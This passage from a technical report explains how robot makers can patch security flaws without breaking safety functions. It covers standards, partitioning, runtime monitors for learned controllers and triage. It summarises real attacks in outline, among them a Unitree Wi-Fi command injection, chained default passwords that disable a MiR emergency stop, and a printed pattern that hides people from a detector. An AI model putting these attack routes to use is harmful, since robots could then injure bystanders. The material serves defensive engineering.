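The final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) still listed the software part as in development after that date, so the 2010 edition remains in force. Before the vote, the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* forecast the new edition for early 2027. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), from the Finnish consultancy Gofore, also gave 2027 as the expected date.

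IEC's summary of the software part lists new requirements on regression testing, but the 2025 draft described them as clarified rather than added. This fits the 2010 edition, which already graded regression validation. According to the same draft, IEC also restored the 2010 requirements on modification, with some clarification, after an earlier draft had changed them. The grades in the table above will therefore probably stay mostly the same.

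Two other changes could make impact analysis easier. Developers will have to analyse how the software could fail while they design its architecture, rather than waiting until the functional safety assessment. IEC has also moved the requirements on traceability, the links from each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, into a table of tasks that continue through the whole lifecycle. Engineers who have kept the failure analysis and these links up to date will already know much of what they need when a patch is urgent. However, the general part adds requirements on the independence of people who carry out safety assurance and makes those on their competence more detailed, which could make suitable reviewers harder to find.

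The security requirements change little. IEC again limits them to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069 for the rest. The scope of the general part's 2025 draft, which BSI published for comment, described protective measures throughout the lifecycle as "essential" once an assessment has identified a foreseeable security risk. IEC's scope summary for the final version omits that sentence.

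Gofore reports that the new edition also includes the "black channel" method for data communication, which developers previously had to look up in separate standards. Designers treat the network as unreliable and add checks at both ends so the receiver can detect when a message is damaged, late or missing. These checks protect a stop signal against electrical interference, but not necessarily against an attacker, who can compute a correct checksum for a forged message unless the designers also use a secret key.

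The new edition adopts the technology classes, but the drafts differ on class III. In the 2025 draft of the general part, IEC 61508 applies to class I software on its own and to class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows safety integrity levels for the hardware that runs such software. The 2025 draft of the software part, also published by BSI, includes classes II and III in its scope without requiring ISO/IEC TS 22440. The two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions, so the editors had probably not finished aligning them.

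IEC's summary of the final version mentions a clarification on artificial intelligence but doesn't resolve the difference. Until the published text does, a manufacturer would be unwise to plan on using a class III component in a safety function. Class II also poses a difficulty if the condition in the general part remains, because the manufacturer would need TS 22440 to apply IEC 61508 to the person detector.

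In the new software part, the annex on "data driven systems" covers systems that engineers adapt through configuration settings. It does not cover machine learning, although its heading could suggest that. Anton Alexeev, who works on functional safety at Gofore, doubts that learned software is ready for safety-critical use yet. He also asks how much statistical testing is enough, which the edition leaves open.

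### ISO 26262 for cars

ISO 26262 distinguishes between a change, which a carmaker makes during the life of a system, and a modification, which creates a new system from an existing one. A security patch for cars on the road is normally a change. The procedure for changes resembles that of IEC 61508 but defines in more detail who decides.

Every change request has a unique identifier, a reason and an exact description. The impact analysis has to identify the affected documents, code and test results, the people and companies involved, and the possible effect on safety. It also has to include a schedule for the work. Authorised people, typically including the project manager, the safety manager and the developers concerned, then accept, reject or postpone the request. If they accept it, the engineers return to the relevant lifecycle phase and repeat the phases that follow.

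When a change affects safety-related functions, the carmaker must also update the independent reviews and the functional safety assessment before release. ISO 26262 calls these checks confirmation measures and ties the assessor's independence to the ASIL, the standard's safety grade. For the assessment, the standard sets no requirement at ASIL A and only recommends a different person from the developer at ASIL B. At ASIL C the assessor must come from a different team. At ASIL D the assessor must come from a different department or organisation and may not depend on the developing department for management, resources or permission to release the product.

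This independence adds time, but it protects the assessor from pressure by a manager who wants to release a patch quickly. A large carmaker has enough departments to arrange it internally, while a robot company with 40 employees would probably have to hire an outside assessor.

ISO 26262 contains little about attackers. It requires organisations to maintain communication between the people responsible for functional safety and those responsible for cybersecurity, and an informative annex describes how their work can interact. The detailed cybersecurity requirements are in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Under that standard, engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace possible attack paths, and rate each attack's feasibility and its harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy. The severity scale for safety comes from ISO 26262.

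ISO/SAE 21434 also covers cars after production. Manufacturers must monitor reports of new weaknesses, analyse those that affect their vehicles and manage the response. They must develop updates under the same standard as the original software. Carmakers can therefore use ISO/SAE 21434 to help decide which flaws need a patch, and ISO 26262 to determine what safety work the patch needs. UN vehicle regulations require a separate approval of the manufacturer's update process.

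In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for learned components. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but performs inadequately, such as when a camera with no fault fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is an early form of standard that ISO can issue before there is full consensus.

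ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements for an AI component, its training and test data, verification, the safety argument and monitoring in use. Much of this would be useful for the delivery robot's detector, whose task is similar to detecting pedestrians from a car. However, the document applies only to road vehicles, so a robot maker can use its methods but cannot claim conformity.

### ISO 13482 for service robots

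ISO 13482, the likely standard for the delivery robot, is the least specific of the three about software changes. The draft of its second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has clauses on stopping, speed control and detecting objects, but none devoted to modifying software. It takes its approach to functional safety from two general machinery standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061.

Both require an impact analysis. Under ISO 13849-1, a manufacturer that changes the application software of a safety function has to analyze the impact and repeat the appropriate development activities. It also has to control who may make changes and keep a history of the changes. For embedded software at performance level e, the highest, ISO 13849-1 generally refers developers to the software part of IEC 61508. A robot maker that follows these references for a demanding safety function therefore ends up using the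 IEC 61508 procedure described above.

IEC 62061 is closer to IEC 61508 because it uses safety integrity levels. Its current main edition introduced a functional safety plan, updated the rules for configuration management (the control of which versions belong together) and added a reference to security requirements. In the consolidated version that IEC (2026) published in March, the security clause starts on page 44 and the next clause on page 45, so the security clause can hardly do more than point to other documents.

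The second edition of ISO 13482 adds a separate clause on cybersecurity, which the 2014 edition lacks. In the draft, the clause has headings for data privacy, data security, access privileges and stable operation, and another clause deals with unauthorised use of the robot's controls. The cybersecurity clause is short, like the one in IEC 62061, and takes up about a page, compared with 17 for the annex that sets performance requirements for safety functions. A robot maker will still need IEC 62443 or something similar for the details of secure development and patching.

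ISO 13482 approaches learning differently from TR 5469. In the 2014 edition, the clause on autonomous decisions requires designers to ensure that a wrong decision does not cause an unacceptable risk of harm, either by making wrong decisions less likely or by limiting their effects. The same requirement applies whether the decision comes from a neural network or from rules a programmer wrote. The draft keeps a clause on autonomous decisions, with headings for safe design, protective measures and verification.

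For the person detector, limiting the effects of wrong decisions is the more practical option. The manufacturer could lower the robot's speed near doorways regardless of the detector's output, or add a certified sensor that covers the space above the scanner's beam. Either would help move the detector from usage level A1 towards level C. Making wrong decisions less likely would require evidence about the detector's error rate, renewed after each retraining. The draft also cites IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 specification for safety-related sensors that protect people, which could help with the evidence about the cameras.

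The new edition would also suit the delivery robot because it adds requirements for robots that use lifts. The final draft is in the approval phase, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics*, so the 2014 edition still applies. The 2024 draft excludes robots made before the new edition's publication date. If that exclusion remains, robots already in office buildings will stay under the 2014 edition, even when the manufacturer patches them years later.

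### The three standards compared

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | ISO 13482 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edition in force** | 2010; final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 | 2018 | 2014; final draft of the second edition in the approval phase |
| **Software changes** | Approved request, impact analysis, return to the right lifecycle phase, retesting by SIL | Similar steps, with a formal decision by authorised people | No procedure of its own; relies on ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 |
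| **Independent check** | From an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4 | No required assessment at ASIL A; a separate department or organisation at ASIL D | Depends on the standard that the manufacturer uses for the safety function |
| **Attackers and networks** | Security threats belong in the hazard and risk analysis; IEC 62443 covers the rest | Safety and security staff must communicate; ISO/SAE 21434 covers the rest | No separate clause in 2014; a short one in the new draft |
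| **Learned components** | 2010 edition advises against AI for fault correction from SIL 2 upwards; the third edition uses technology classes | No specific rules; ISO/PAS 8800 extends it to AI in road vehicles | A wrong autonomous decision must not cause unacceptable risk, whatever the technology |
| **Deadline for a patch** | None | None | None |

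## Designing a robot so that most patches leave its safety functions alone

A robot's original design largely determines how often engineers can conclude that a patch does not affect functional safety. If braking, Bluetooth and route planning share one program, almost any fix could affect the braking. Designers can avoid this by keeping the safety functions in a small part that rarely changes and proving that the rest of the robot cannot interfere with it, a property called freedom from interference. Engineers can then patch the rest without reassessing the evidence for the safety functions.

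The proof has to cover two kinds of failure. In a cascading failure, a fault in one part causes a fault in another, such as when a crashing Bluetooth driver also stops the person detector. In a common-cause failure, a single event, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables both parts. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) applies this to learned software. If engineers find and remove the causes of both kinds of failure, they can treat a learned component as unrelated to safety, but the mechanism that supervises it then has to meet the safety integrity level that the learned component would have needed.

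### A separate safety controller

The most direct way to separate the two sides is to give the safety functions their own computer, as on the delivery robot. The manufacturer has to show that nothing the main computer sends can prevent or delay a stop, and that an electrical fault in the main computer cannot disable the brakes.

It also has to show that the safety controller's settings remain correct whatever the main computer does. Suppose the scanner's protective zone is just long enough for the robot to brake from 1.5 metres per second. If a patch to the drive software lets the robot reach 2 metres per second, it needs almost 1.8 times the braking distance and could hit someone, even though nobody has changed the safety controller. Designers can prevent this by having the safety controller enforce the speed limit using its own wheel sensors.

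The evidence for a separate safety chain can be very complete. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), cites the company's reference design for an emergency stop, which consists of a button, a safety controller and two contactors (heavy-duty switches that cut the power). Together they have a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years. The calculation doesn't include the machine's ordinary control software, so a patch to that software doesn't change the figure.

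### Partitions on a shared processor

A second computer adds cost and takes up space, so designers sometimes divide one processor into partitions instead. *Quarantine-mode based Live Patching for Zero Downtime Safety-critical Systems* (Mugarza Inchausti, 2019) defines a partition as an execution environment independent of the others in memory and time. The INTEGRITY operating system, certified to SIL 3 under IEC 61508, gives each partition a protected region of memory and a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. When the slot ends, the operating system stops the partition, whether or not it has finished, and starts the next one.

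A patch inside one partition leaves the evidence for the other partitions valid if the memory regions and the schedule stay the same. The manufacturer also has to show that partitions can't disturb each other through anything they share. On a processor with several cores, for example, one partition can slow another by keeping their shared memory busy, without reading or writing the other's data. If a safety partition receives data from a patched one, it has to remain safe whatever values arrive.

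The schedule is the most likely obstacle for security patches, because encryption and extra checks take time. If the patched software doesn't fit its time slot, the engineers have to change the schedule and repeat the timing analysis for the other partitions. They can avoid this by leaving spare time in each slot from the start.

#### Cetratus: updating software while it runs

Mugarza Inchausti's thesis presents Cetratus, a prototype for patching such a system without switching it off. Every component that may need updates has two partitions. The system checks the patch's digital signature and obtains approval from a second person, the auditor. It then loads the new version into one partition while the old version runs in the other.

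Both versions then receive the same inputs, but only the old version's outputs have any effect. Mugarza Inchausti calls this stage quarantine. The auditor compares the results and can reject the new version or approve the switch. The system also cancels the update if it can't transfer the old version's internal data to the new one within a single cycle.

The first case study was a building's energy management system on an industrial computer. The patch encrypted consumption data before sending it to a cloud service. The system's response time stayed within its 25-millisecond cycle even while both the old and patched versions were running. Because the controllers for the battery and the electric car charger had safety requirements, Mugarza Inchausti gave them no second partition, which made them impossible to update this way.

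In the second study, the patch replaced an ageing method of authenticating radio messages between a train and the track. The test was done in a laboratory, with a cable in place of the radio. Processor use peaked at 13.56% while the system loaded the patch and at 13.02% during quarantine. The larger drawback is that each updatable component needs twice the memory and twice the reserved processor time.

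The railway test also exposed a hazard during quarantine. The train received an order, authenticated with the new method, to reduce its permitted speed to 120 km/h. The new version processed the order, but its outputs were not yet in use. The old version could not verify the order and discarded it, so the permitted speed stayed at 250 km/h until another order arrived after the switch. Mugarza Inchausti's remedy is to send every order twice, once with each authentication method. The partitions worked as intended, but the update still made the train temporarily less safe, so an impact analysis has to cover the changeover as well as the finished version.

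Mugarza Inchausti considers Cetratus consistent with IEC 61508 and IEC 62443, but leaves open how the auditor should establish that a new version is correct. The delivery robot can restart overnight, so it has little need for updates while it is running. It could still benefit from a trial run on real inputs before a new version takes control.

### Safety messages over an untrusted network

Safety messages often share a network with other traffic. In a white channel, every radio, switch and driver between the two endpoints must be developed to functional safety standards, so any patch to those parts would mean reviewing the safety evidence again. A black channel avoids this because only the endpoints have to meet those standards.

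PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol of this kind, adds a sequence number and a checksum to each message. The receiver also runs a watchdog, a timer that triggers the safe state if no valid message arrives in time. In the Siemens experiment, a message over industrial Wi-Fi normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog allowed up to 192.

A patch to the Wi-Fi driver leaves this evidence valid as long as the endpoints and the watchdog setting do not change. If the new driver is slower, the robot may stop more often than necessary, but a late message will not make it miss a stop.

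That argument covers only accidental errors. The OPC Foundation restricts its specification for safety messages over OPC UA, an industrial communication standard, to functional safety. It leaves security out of the compliance tests and requires a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for the final application. If a manufacturer patches the underlying encryption, the evidence about checksums and timers still holds, but the manufacturer has to reassess whether an attacker could now forge a message.

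### Monitors that override a learned controller

A partition can stop a learned controller from corrupting other software, but the controller can still send a valid command that drives the robot's arm into someone. A runtime monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* includes this kind of supervision among its measures for controlling AI systems.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides such a safety filter into a monitor that checks each proposed command, a fallback controller that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for replacing rejected commands. The filter keeps the robot safe if the robot starts in a state from which the fallback can protect it, the filter blocks every command that fails the check, and the fallback's commands always pass. In a related design called Simplex, a verified backup controller takes over completely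 from the advanced one. According to *Physical AI*, a filter also needs up-to-date measurements with known error limits, and a fallback for when its calculation fails.

These conditions can hold even if the learned controller performs poorly. If the manufacturer can prove that they hold for every possible command, it can replace the controller without reassessing the monitor's safety evidence. But a new version of the controller invalidates any proof that relies on how the present one behaves.

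*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that comes close to the first case. The filter keeps a tool on a Unitree G1's arm at least 5 centimetres from every modelled obstacle except the switch the operator has selected. If it can't find a command that does so, the arm holds its position. A person in a virtual-reality headset supplied the commands, but the filter would apply the same limits to a learned controller. The robot operated the right switch in 10 of 12 rounds and never operated the wrong one. In a separate simulated task, all nine runs with the filter ended safely, compared with five of nine without it.

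*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for learned robot controllers. In simulation, the monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases and did not reduce task success, which is good evidence that they rarely interfere with the robot's tasks. The evidence of safety is weaker, because in most of the tests the monitoring layer itself counted the violations and would not have counted any it missed.

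A monitor can also be learned. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a learned monitor on a robot arm with a learned controller. When the monitor raises an alarm, the arm stops and its joint brakes lock. Without this protection, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe region. No fault-free run set off an alarm. But the monitor depends on both the controller and a learned boundary of the safe region, so a manufacturer that updates the controller has to test the monitor again.

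### Which side each part of the delivery robot is on

Suppose the manufacturer puts the person detector, the radio software and the route planner in separate partitions on the main computer. The safety controller limits the robot to 0.6 metres per second unless it receives a fresh "nobody nearby" message from the detector that passes the black-channel checks. If a patch makes the detector crash or miss the watchdog's deadline, the robot slows down.

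| Part | Location | When a patch leaves the safety evidence valid |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and speed limit | Safety controller | Separation doesn't help, because the patch changes a safety function |
| Person detector | Own partition | Only if the robot is safe at full speed without it |
| Bluetooth and Wi-Fi | Own partition | If the software keeps to its memory and time limits |
| Route planner and lift calls | Own partition | If the safety controller can prevent harm on any route |
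| Partitioning software | Beneath all the partitions | Separation doesn't help, because the partitions depend on it |
| Update server | Outside the robot | If the robot itself checks every update before installing it |

A scanner whose beam runs just above the floor isn't enough to meet the condition for the route planner, because a faulty planner could send the robot towards a staircase and the scanner wouldn't detect the drop. The manufacturer would have to connect a drop sensor to the safety controller or treat the planner as safety-related.

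### When safety depends on learned perception

The design above fails if the detector's "nobody nearby" message arrives on time and intact while somebody is standing in a doorway. The safety controller has no other information about that person, because the scanner covers only the space at ankle height. A monitor can check a command against the positions of people and objects only if it has a reliable source for those positions. Liu and colleagues' filter has the same limit, because its 5-centimetre margin is only as accurate as the model the filter builds from the robot's camera.

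If the flaw is in the detector itself, the patch therefore changes something the safety case relies on. Morikawa and Matsubara likewise conclude that engineers must validate the whole learned system again after retraining. With separation, engineers still don't have to repeat the brake and radio tests. To avoid retesting the detector as a safety function, the manufacturer would have to add the certified sensor or lower the speed near doorways.

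### When the flaw is in the protected part

A flaw in the safety controller or the partitioning software is the worst case for this design, because everything else depends on them. Keeping the safety functions separate cannot justify a shorter check of a patch to either one. Cetratus would not help, since its safety-related components had no second partition. Schneider Electric has released hot fixes for flaws of this kind.

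Even then, keeping the protected part small gives engineers less code to study and retest, and it lets designers leave out Bluetooth, web servers and other features that attackers commonly use to get in. On the delivery robot, an attacker would normally have to take over the main computer before reaching the safety controller.

A flaw in the partitioning software undermines more of the engineers' earlier work, because they relied on the partitions each time they concluded that a Bluetooth patch could not affect the detector. If an attacker can break out of the Bluetooth partition, that conclusion no longer holds against attacks, even if the partitions still keep accidental faults from spreading. The manufacturer has to review the conclusion for every robot in the fleet, including those with fully patched Bluetooth software.

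### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The delivery robot has wheels, so its safety controller can stop it by cutting the drive and applying the brakes. A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because the usual methods assume that a machine without power is safe. A humanoid has to keep balancing to stop, so its balance software is part of the safety function. That software is often learned, and on the G1 it runs on a computer without a safety rating.

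Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a G1 with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a certified safety controller that sends the stop command over wireless PROFIsafe. They could assess this external chain with established methods, but not the robot's response to the command. The robot also had an obstacle stop based on its own laser sensor, but they left this function out of the safety argument because nobody had established its reliability.

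The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and the researchers put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, assuming the normal network delay. With the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is almost 1.3 seconds, and a person at the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time. The whole cell measured 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot came to a balanced standstill all 12 times the researchers interrupted the connection. This result is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%.

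Other researchers train software monitors to predict whether a humanoid can still stop without falling or hitting something. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested one on five new runs of a real G1 humanoid. It correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, higher floor friction reduced its accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%.

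Sun and colleagues also argue that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, because a stricter setting detects more than 99% of unsafe states. That result is not enough, because it measures accuracy on sampled states in a simulator rather than a failure rate in service, and SIL 2 also sets requirements for how engineers develop the software and hardware. The stricter setting recognised only 62% of safe states, so the robot would often stop unnecessarily. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the later Siemens study, which concludes that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable argument.

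The monitor's training data come from one task, so a new task controller may require new data. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*. They train a stopping controller and a check on whether the robot can still stop, and give neither any information about the robot's task. If the check indicates that the robot can't stop, the robot makes its joints yield to soften its fall.

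The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated stops from unfamiliar movements. Of the stops that were going to fail, the check wrongly approved 3.89% in tests on familiar states and 18.5% on unfamiliar movements. A manufacturer can therefore update the task controller without retraining the stopping software, but it can't just reuse the old test results. It has to show that the new controller keeps the robot out of states where the check is unreliable, for example by limiting the robot's walking speed.

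ISO's standard for these robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is at the committee draft stage. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group. That points to publication around mid-2028. The standard will apply only to industrial robots.

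## Deciding whether a fix affects safety and what to do until it is installed

Separation makes it likely that a patch won't affect the safety functions, but an engineer still has to check this for each patch, sometimes after an exploit has been published. A more dangerous flaw means the robots need protection sooner, but the amount of testing depends on what the fix could break. Fixing a flaw that lets a stranger steer the robot may only require adding a length check, while fixing one that hardly anyone can reach may affect every program on the main computer.

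### The triage procedure

Triage starts with checking whether an attacker can reach the flaw. The engineer tries to reach it on a test robot with the same software and settings as the customers' robots, then records which network or radio link and which passwords were needed, and which versions are vulnerable. In the Unitree flaw that IEEE RAS described, the robot accepted anyone who encrypted the word "unitree" with a key that was already public. It then ran any commands that the person entered in place of a Wi-Fi name and password. If a vulnerable service doesn't run on any robot in the field, its fix can wait for the next regular release. Mayoral-Vilches expects authorities enforcing the Cyber Resilience Act to ask whether a flaw was reachable in the product as shipped, so the engineer's record may be useful later.

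General severity scores are a poor substitute for this step. Mayoral-Vilches examined exploited flaws in the EU's database and found that in recent years attackers took 3 to 11 days to use them, whatever their severity band. Attackers were slower to use the flaws that EPSS, a score for the probability of exploitation, had rated most likely to be exploited. The analysis covers only exploited flaws, so it can't show whether the scores help identify the few flaws that attackers will use. But it suggests that a moderate score doesn't give the manufacturer extra time.

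The engineer then asks whether an attacker who has used the flaw could go on to reach a safety function. IEC (2023) warns in its machinery specification TS 63074 that attackers can exploit weaknesses in a safety control system directly or through other parts of the machine. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) describes an indirect attack. MiR, a Danish maker of transport robots, had shipped robots before June 2020 with default passwords on their safety controllers. An attacker needed access to the robot's internal network to use these passwords, but another flaw gave that access through the robot's Wi-Fi. Together, the two flaws let someone nearby disable the emergency stop, a risk that an engineer who looked at the Wi-Fi flaw alone would have missed. *CVE-2020-10276*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), adds that navigation would continue to work normally, so staff would probably notice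 nothing until the robot failed to stop for somebody.

To check whether installing the fix could disturb a safety function, the engineer then compares the old and new software file by file and explains every difference.

How much checking a fix needs depends on whether it affects safety. If it can't affect a safety function, the engineer records the reason, tests the fix and repeats a few stop tests. If it might, the engineer repeats the tests of every function it could affect. If it changes a safety function, the engineer returns to the relevant phase of development, as IEC 61508 requires. An engineer who can't tell should assume that the fix affects safety. An urgent flaw calls for stronger protection while the checking goes on, but it doesn't justify less checking.

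### Rockwell's procedure for safety-controller firmware

Rockwell Automation publishes a working version of this procedure for customers who use its safety controllers. According to its *Firmware Upgrade Guidelines for Safety Controllers*, all major and minor firmware releases for these controllers are certified for safety use. Customers still have to do their own impact analysis because each runs a different safety program.

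The customer reads the release notes of every version from the installed one to the new one, looking for changes to safety-related functions, and then checks whether the new firmware is compatible with the rest of the hardware and software. The customer then assesses the hazards and risks of the changes found to decide what to test. Rockwell Automation allows the customer to test only those items. Finally, the customer has to replace the safety signature, a code that identifies the tested version of the safety program. For any change to validated software, Rockwell's *Edit a Safety Application* requires at least functional tests of everything affected and written records of the changes and the results.

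This is a good model because the customer can test less, but only for a documented reason. However, it depends on the supplier's release notes, so the customer's analysis will miss any change the notes omit.

Certified firmware can also contain defects. A notice from Rockwell Automation describes one in versions 31 and 32 for the GuardLogix 5580, a safety controller with a main unit and a safety partner. After an engineer edited the running program, the main unit cleared its record of the edit but the partner did not. At the next edit or power cycle, the partner had an unrecoverable fault. Engineers who tested their edit without making another or restarting the controller would not have seen the problem.

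### Couplings that are easy to miss

When a quick verdict of "not safety-related" is wrong, it is usually because two programs share something that doesn't appear in the design diagram. The examples below are for the delivery robot.

| What the programs share | How a fix can disturb a safety function | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | A new security check runs longer and delays the person detector | Measure the longest run times under heavy load |
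| Memory | The patched program slowly uses up memory that the detector needs | Run the robot for several days and track memory use |
| Libraries | The fix replaces an encryption library that the detector's messages also use | List every program that loads the changed library |
| Network | Encryption makes messages larger and slower | Measure delays with the whole fleet connected |
| Build tools | A new compiler translates unchanged code differently | Compare the hashes of all rebuilt files and test those that differ |
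| Settings | The installer resets the camera angle to its default | Compare all settings before and after |
| Start-up | After a restart, the robot moves before the detector is ready | Restart the robot repeatedly, including in mid-journey |

Rockwell warns its customers that the compiler can change with the firmware, so they have to confirm that their safety program still compiles correctly even if they haven't edited it.

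Some delays can get past the watchdog described earlier, which slows the robot when a "nobody nearby" message is late. Suppose the camera takes 15 images per second and a fix to its driver adds a queue of five images. The detector now works on an image that is a third of a second old, but its messages still arrive on time and pass every check. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot has moved half a metre since the camera took the image. Designers can catch this delay by including the time of the image in each message and having the safety controller reject messages based on old images.

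A coupling matters only if it keeps the safety function from performing as required. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020), a specification for industrial control systems also known as PAS 63325, defines a conflict as a case where safety and security measures are not coordinated and a safety measure can't reach its required performance. Suppose an order to slow the delivery robot has to take effect within 200 milliseconds and currently takes 150. A security check that adds 20 milliseconds causes no conflict, but one that adds 80 does.

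When safety and security conflict, IEC requires engineers to find a design compromise that keeps the risk tolerable, and neither automatically takes priority. With the slower security check, the order takes 230 milliseconds, during which the robot covers 34.5 centimetres instead of the permitted 30. Reducing its top speed to 1.3 metres per second brings the distance back to 30 centimetres and shortens the braking distance. The engineers could instead look for a faster security check.

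The specification also requires the organisation to analyse the effect of a security patch on the safety function and test it if necessary. If the organisation can't install the patch immediately, it should keep track of the flaw and look for compensating measures that don't impair safety. IEC withdrew the specification on 1 January 2025, but documents of this type can remain valid for at most four years, so the withdrawal doesn't imply that the advice was wrong. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), the technical report TR 63069, is still current and has clauses on trade-offs and incident handling.

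### Four fixes on the delivery robot

These examples assume the partitioned design from the previous section. The flaws and the working times are invented, except where a source is named.

#### The Bluetooth service

A missing length check lets anyone within radio range take over the Bluetooth partition. The attacker can then send false destinations to the route planner but, if the partitions work as intended, can't alter the detector or the safety controller. The flaw is still urgent because a false destination could make the robot block a fire exit or, if it has no drop sensor, fall down a staircase.

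The fix changes one program in one partition. If the file comparison shows no other difference and the program stays within its memory and time limits, the fix doesn't affect functional safety. The engineers run the exploit against the patched robot, send the service malformed messages and measure the service's run time under heavy Bluetooth traffic. They then drive one robot at a test obstacle to confirm that it stops, and a colleague who didn't write the fix reviews the finding. This might take two or three days. The finding would be different if the programmers had fixed the bug by upgrading an encryption library that the detector also uses.

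#### The operating-system kernel

The kernel is the core of the operating system and divides memory and processor time among the partitions. Suppose a kernel flaw lets a program in one partition write to the memory of another. To use this flaw, an attacker must first be able to run code on the robot, which the Bluetooth flaw allows. The attacker could then make the detector report "nobody nearby" while the corridor is full of people.

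The fix affects safety even if it is only ten lines long, because the evidence for every partition depends on the kernel. The engineers have to repeat the separation tests, in which one program tries to exceed its memory and time limits, and measure the detector's run time again. If the detector normally needs 70 milliseconds of its 80-millisecond time slot and the fix makes it 15% slower, it needs 80.5 milliseconds and never finishes within its slot. The robot would then travel slowly all day, which is safe but makes it much less useful.

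The engineers don't have to repeat the detector's accuracy tests if they can show that it still produces the same outputs. They can run a large set of recorded images through the old and new systems and compare the results, which should match because the model hasn't changed. With automated tests, the whole job might take two weeks. If the operating system has its own certificate, the manufacturer also needs the operating system's supplier to confirm that it covers the new version.

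#### The person detector

A researcher publishes a pattern that prevents the detector from detecting anyone who wears it on a shirt. Anybody with a printer can use this flaw, and disconnecting the robot from its networks doesn't help. The attacker doesn't need a way to reach a safety function either, because the safety case relies on the detector.

The fix is to retrain the model with pictures of the pattern. This changes the safety function itself, so the engineers have to test the whole detector again. Their other tests remain valid if the new model fits in the same memory and time slot.

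The manufacturer can make the robots safer before the retraining is finished. If it blocks the "nobody nearby" message, the robots stay slow, just as they do when the detector crashes. The engineers have already tested that behaviour, so the manufacturer can switch to it on the day it learns of the flaw, provided that the designers included a way to block the message.

#### The safety controller's firmware

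On 14 July 2026, Rockwell Automation's *CompactLogix, ControlLogix, Compact GuardLogix and GuardLogix Buffer Overflow* (2026) disclosed three flaws in controller families that include safety controllers. An attacker could use an invalid project or file to put a controller into a non-recoverable fault. Rockwell found the flaws in its own testing, knew of no attacks and offered corrected firmware. It listed no workaround, but advised customers who couldn't upgrade to follow its general security practices and consider disabling the memory card. Seven weeks later, CISA (2026) listed another advisory that covered GuardLogix controllers.

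How much customers had to check depended partly on which firmware versions Rockwell had corrected. Rockwell fixed one of the flaws in the GuardLogix 5580 in versions 34, 35 and 36, so customers could stay close to the firmware they had already tested. It fixed a similar flaw in the GuardLogix 5570 only in version 36, so a customer on version 35 had to analyse everything else that had changed between the two versions.

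If the delivery robot's controller had a flaw like this, an attacker could reach it only through the main computer. An attack would cut drive power and make the robot brake, which is inconvenient but unlikely to hurt anyone. Any firmware fix would still affect safety, because the firmware runs the stop and the speed limit. The engineers would follow Rockwell's steps, then repeat all the stop and speed tests with the robot empty and fully loaded, before and after a restart. This may take less time than the kernel fix because the controller has only a few functions.

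A technician should install the firmware with the robot out of service. Rockwell's controllers accept updates only while their safety lock is off, when someone could also alter the safety program. Until the technician installs the firmware, the manufacturer can block every connection from the main computer to the controller except the safety messages. Some flaws in safety controllers can be fixed without new firmware. For example, MiR gave each new robot a unique password and told owners of older robots to change theirs.

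### Compensating measures and what they cost

Every measure that protects people until the patch is ready also makes the robot less useful.

| Measure | What it helps against | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Bluetooth | Attackers within radio range | Technicians need a cable for set-up and repairs |
| Move the robots to an isolated Wi-Fi network | Attackers on the internet or the office network | No remote support, and no lifts unless the lift controller is on the same network |
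| Keep the speed at 0.6 m/s | Flaws in the detector, and severe injuries in any collision | A 60-metre corridor takes 100 seconds instead of 40 |
| Operate only at night | Most encounters with people | Post arrives the next morning |
| Send an employee along with each robot | Collisions that the employee can see coming | The robot saves hardly any labour |
| Park the whole fleet | Almost every attack that needs a moving robot | Staff carry the post themselves |

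The temporary measure has to suit the flaw. Turning off the detector's messages protects against the printed pattern, but an attacker who controls the main computer could forge them. To guard against this, the safety controller needs its own slow mode that only a technician with a physical key can switch off.

Designers have to build such switches in before anyone needs them. After the 2025 Unitree disclosure, IEEE RAS reported, Mayoral-Vilches advised using isolated Wi-Fi networks and disabling Bluetooth, but said owners would have to hack the robot to secure it properly. The researchers who found the flaw warned that an attacker could stop a robot from installing new firmware, so a manufacturer has to check whether an attacker already controls the robot before relying on a patch sent over the network.

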